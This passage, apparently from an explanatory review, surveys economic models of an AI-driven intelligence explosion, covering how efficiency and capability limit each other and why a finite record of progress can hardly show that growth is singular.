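In many models that produce a singularity, *A* is efficiency, so the amount of AI labour becomes infinite. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". A fixed AI model that became a million times cheaper to run could supply a million times as many workers, but none would be cleverer than before.

Standard models assume that enough less capable workers can substitute for better ones. If research effort is just the sum of everyone's labour, then some number of first-year computer science students must together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

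His own model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Since research needs all the tasks, the ones left to people limit the total. However efficient AI becomes, research output can't exceed:

output of human researchers alone × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even infinite efficiency raises research output less than sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. An efficiency explosion would therefore raise output only up to a limit unless capability also grew. Growing capability without efficiency would not sustain runaway growth either, because a fixed amount of AI labour would have to cover more and more tasks.

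An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough compared with research inputs. The ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1, but its 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of simulations. This ranking depends on METR's tasks being representative of real research tasks in length, but METR did not select them for that.

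The boundary between capability and efficiency is also a modelling choice. Tadepalli assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so he counts an AI that writes better code at the same cost as more efficient. Most people would call it more capable. Other models use a different boundary, so a finding that efficiency is the bottleneck in one model needn't hold in another.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way efficiency could improve faster than intelligence. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, such as optimising code against a clear test. Broader capabilities accelerate too, but only if efficiency gains keep improving them enough. They could stall if, for example, suitable training data ran out.

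Compute can impose a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues construct an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With compute fixed at 100 units, capability can't exceed 10,000, even if efficiency becomes infinite. Efficiency and capability are then not similar in Ord's sense, and a singularity in efficiency doesn't carry over to capability.

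Ord raises the same doubt about effective compute. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that surpasses people at other work. But he also suggests treating efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

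### What a finite record can show

Whether growth is singular depends on how it behaves all the way to infinity, but any record of AI progress is finite. The next table shows the feedback model with three nearly identical exponents, each starting with *A* doubling every 4.5 months.

| Exponent | Growth of *A* after five years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,900-fold | Never |
| 1 | 10,300-fold | Never |
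| 1.01 | 16,200-fold | After 54 years |

After five years, the highest path is 2.4 times the lowest, a small gap compared with the uncertainty in AI measures. A forecaster who cares about those five years therefore has little reason to ask which path has a singularity. But an exponent of 1.39 would matter a great deal, because its singularity is only 17 months away.

Even strong acceleration doesn't show that growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would always stay finite. An exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but the exponent could fall later, or a minimum length for each feedback round could turn accelerating growth into a fast exponential.

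Li and colleagues cite the example of Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate began to fall within about a decade.

Detecting acceleration at all may take a large part of the time available. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees the exact date of every improvement. Each improvement multiplies *A* by the same factor, and the observer has to decide whether they are arriving at a steady rate or faster and faster. For small improvements, the number the observer must see is about:

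*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement, and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. If the exponent is 1.39 and each improvement is 10%, the observer needs about 29 improvements. By then, about 65% of the expected time to the singularity has passed. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs about 130, but they arrive faster, so only about 40% of the time has passed. Real observers would need longer, since they don't know the starting rate or see every improvement. The test uses only the dates of improvements, but deciding which improvements are equal in size again requires a scale.

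Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses what would otherwise be years of advances into months or less. This definition does not mention infinity. It compares the dates on which AI reaches the same level with and without the feedback, so relabelling the levels does not change the result, just as it does not change the lag between open-weight and closed models. With Li and colleagues' values, *A* grows about 370-fold in 15 months. Steady exponential growth at the starting rate would take 38 months, so the feedback saves 23 months.

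However, researchers could observe only the path with feedback. They would have to estimate how AI would have progressed without it. Extending the earlier trend as a straight line in *A* instead of log *A* would put the same level almost 200 years away.
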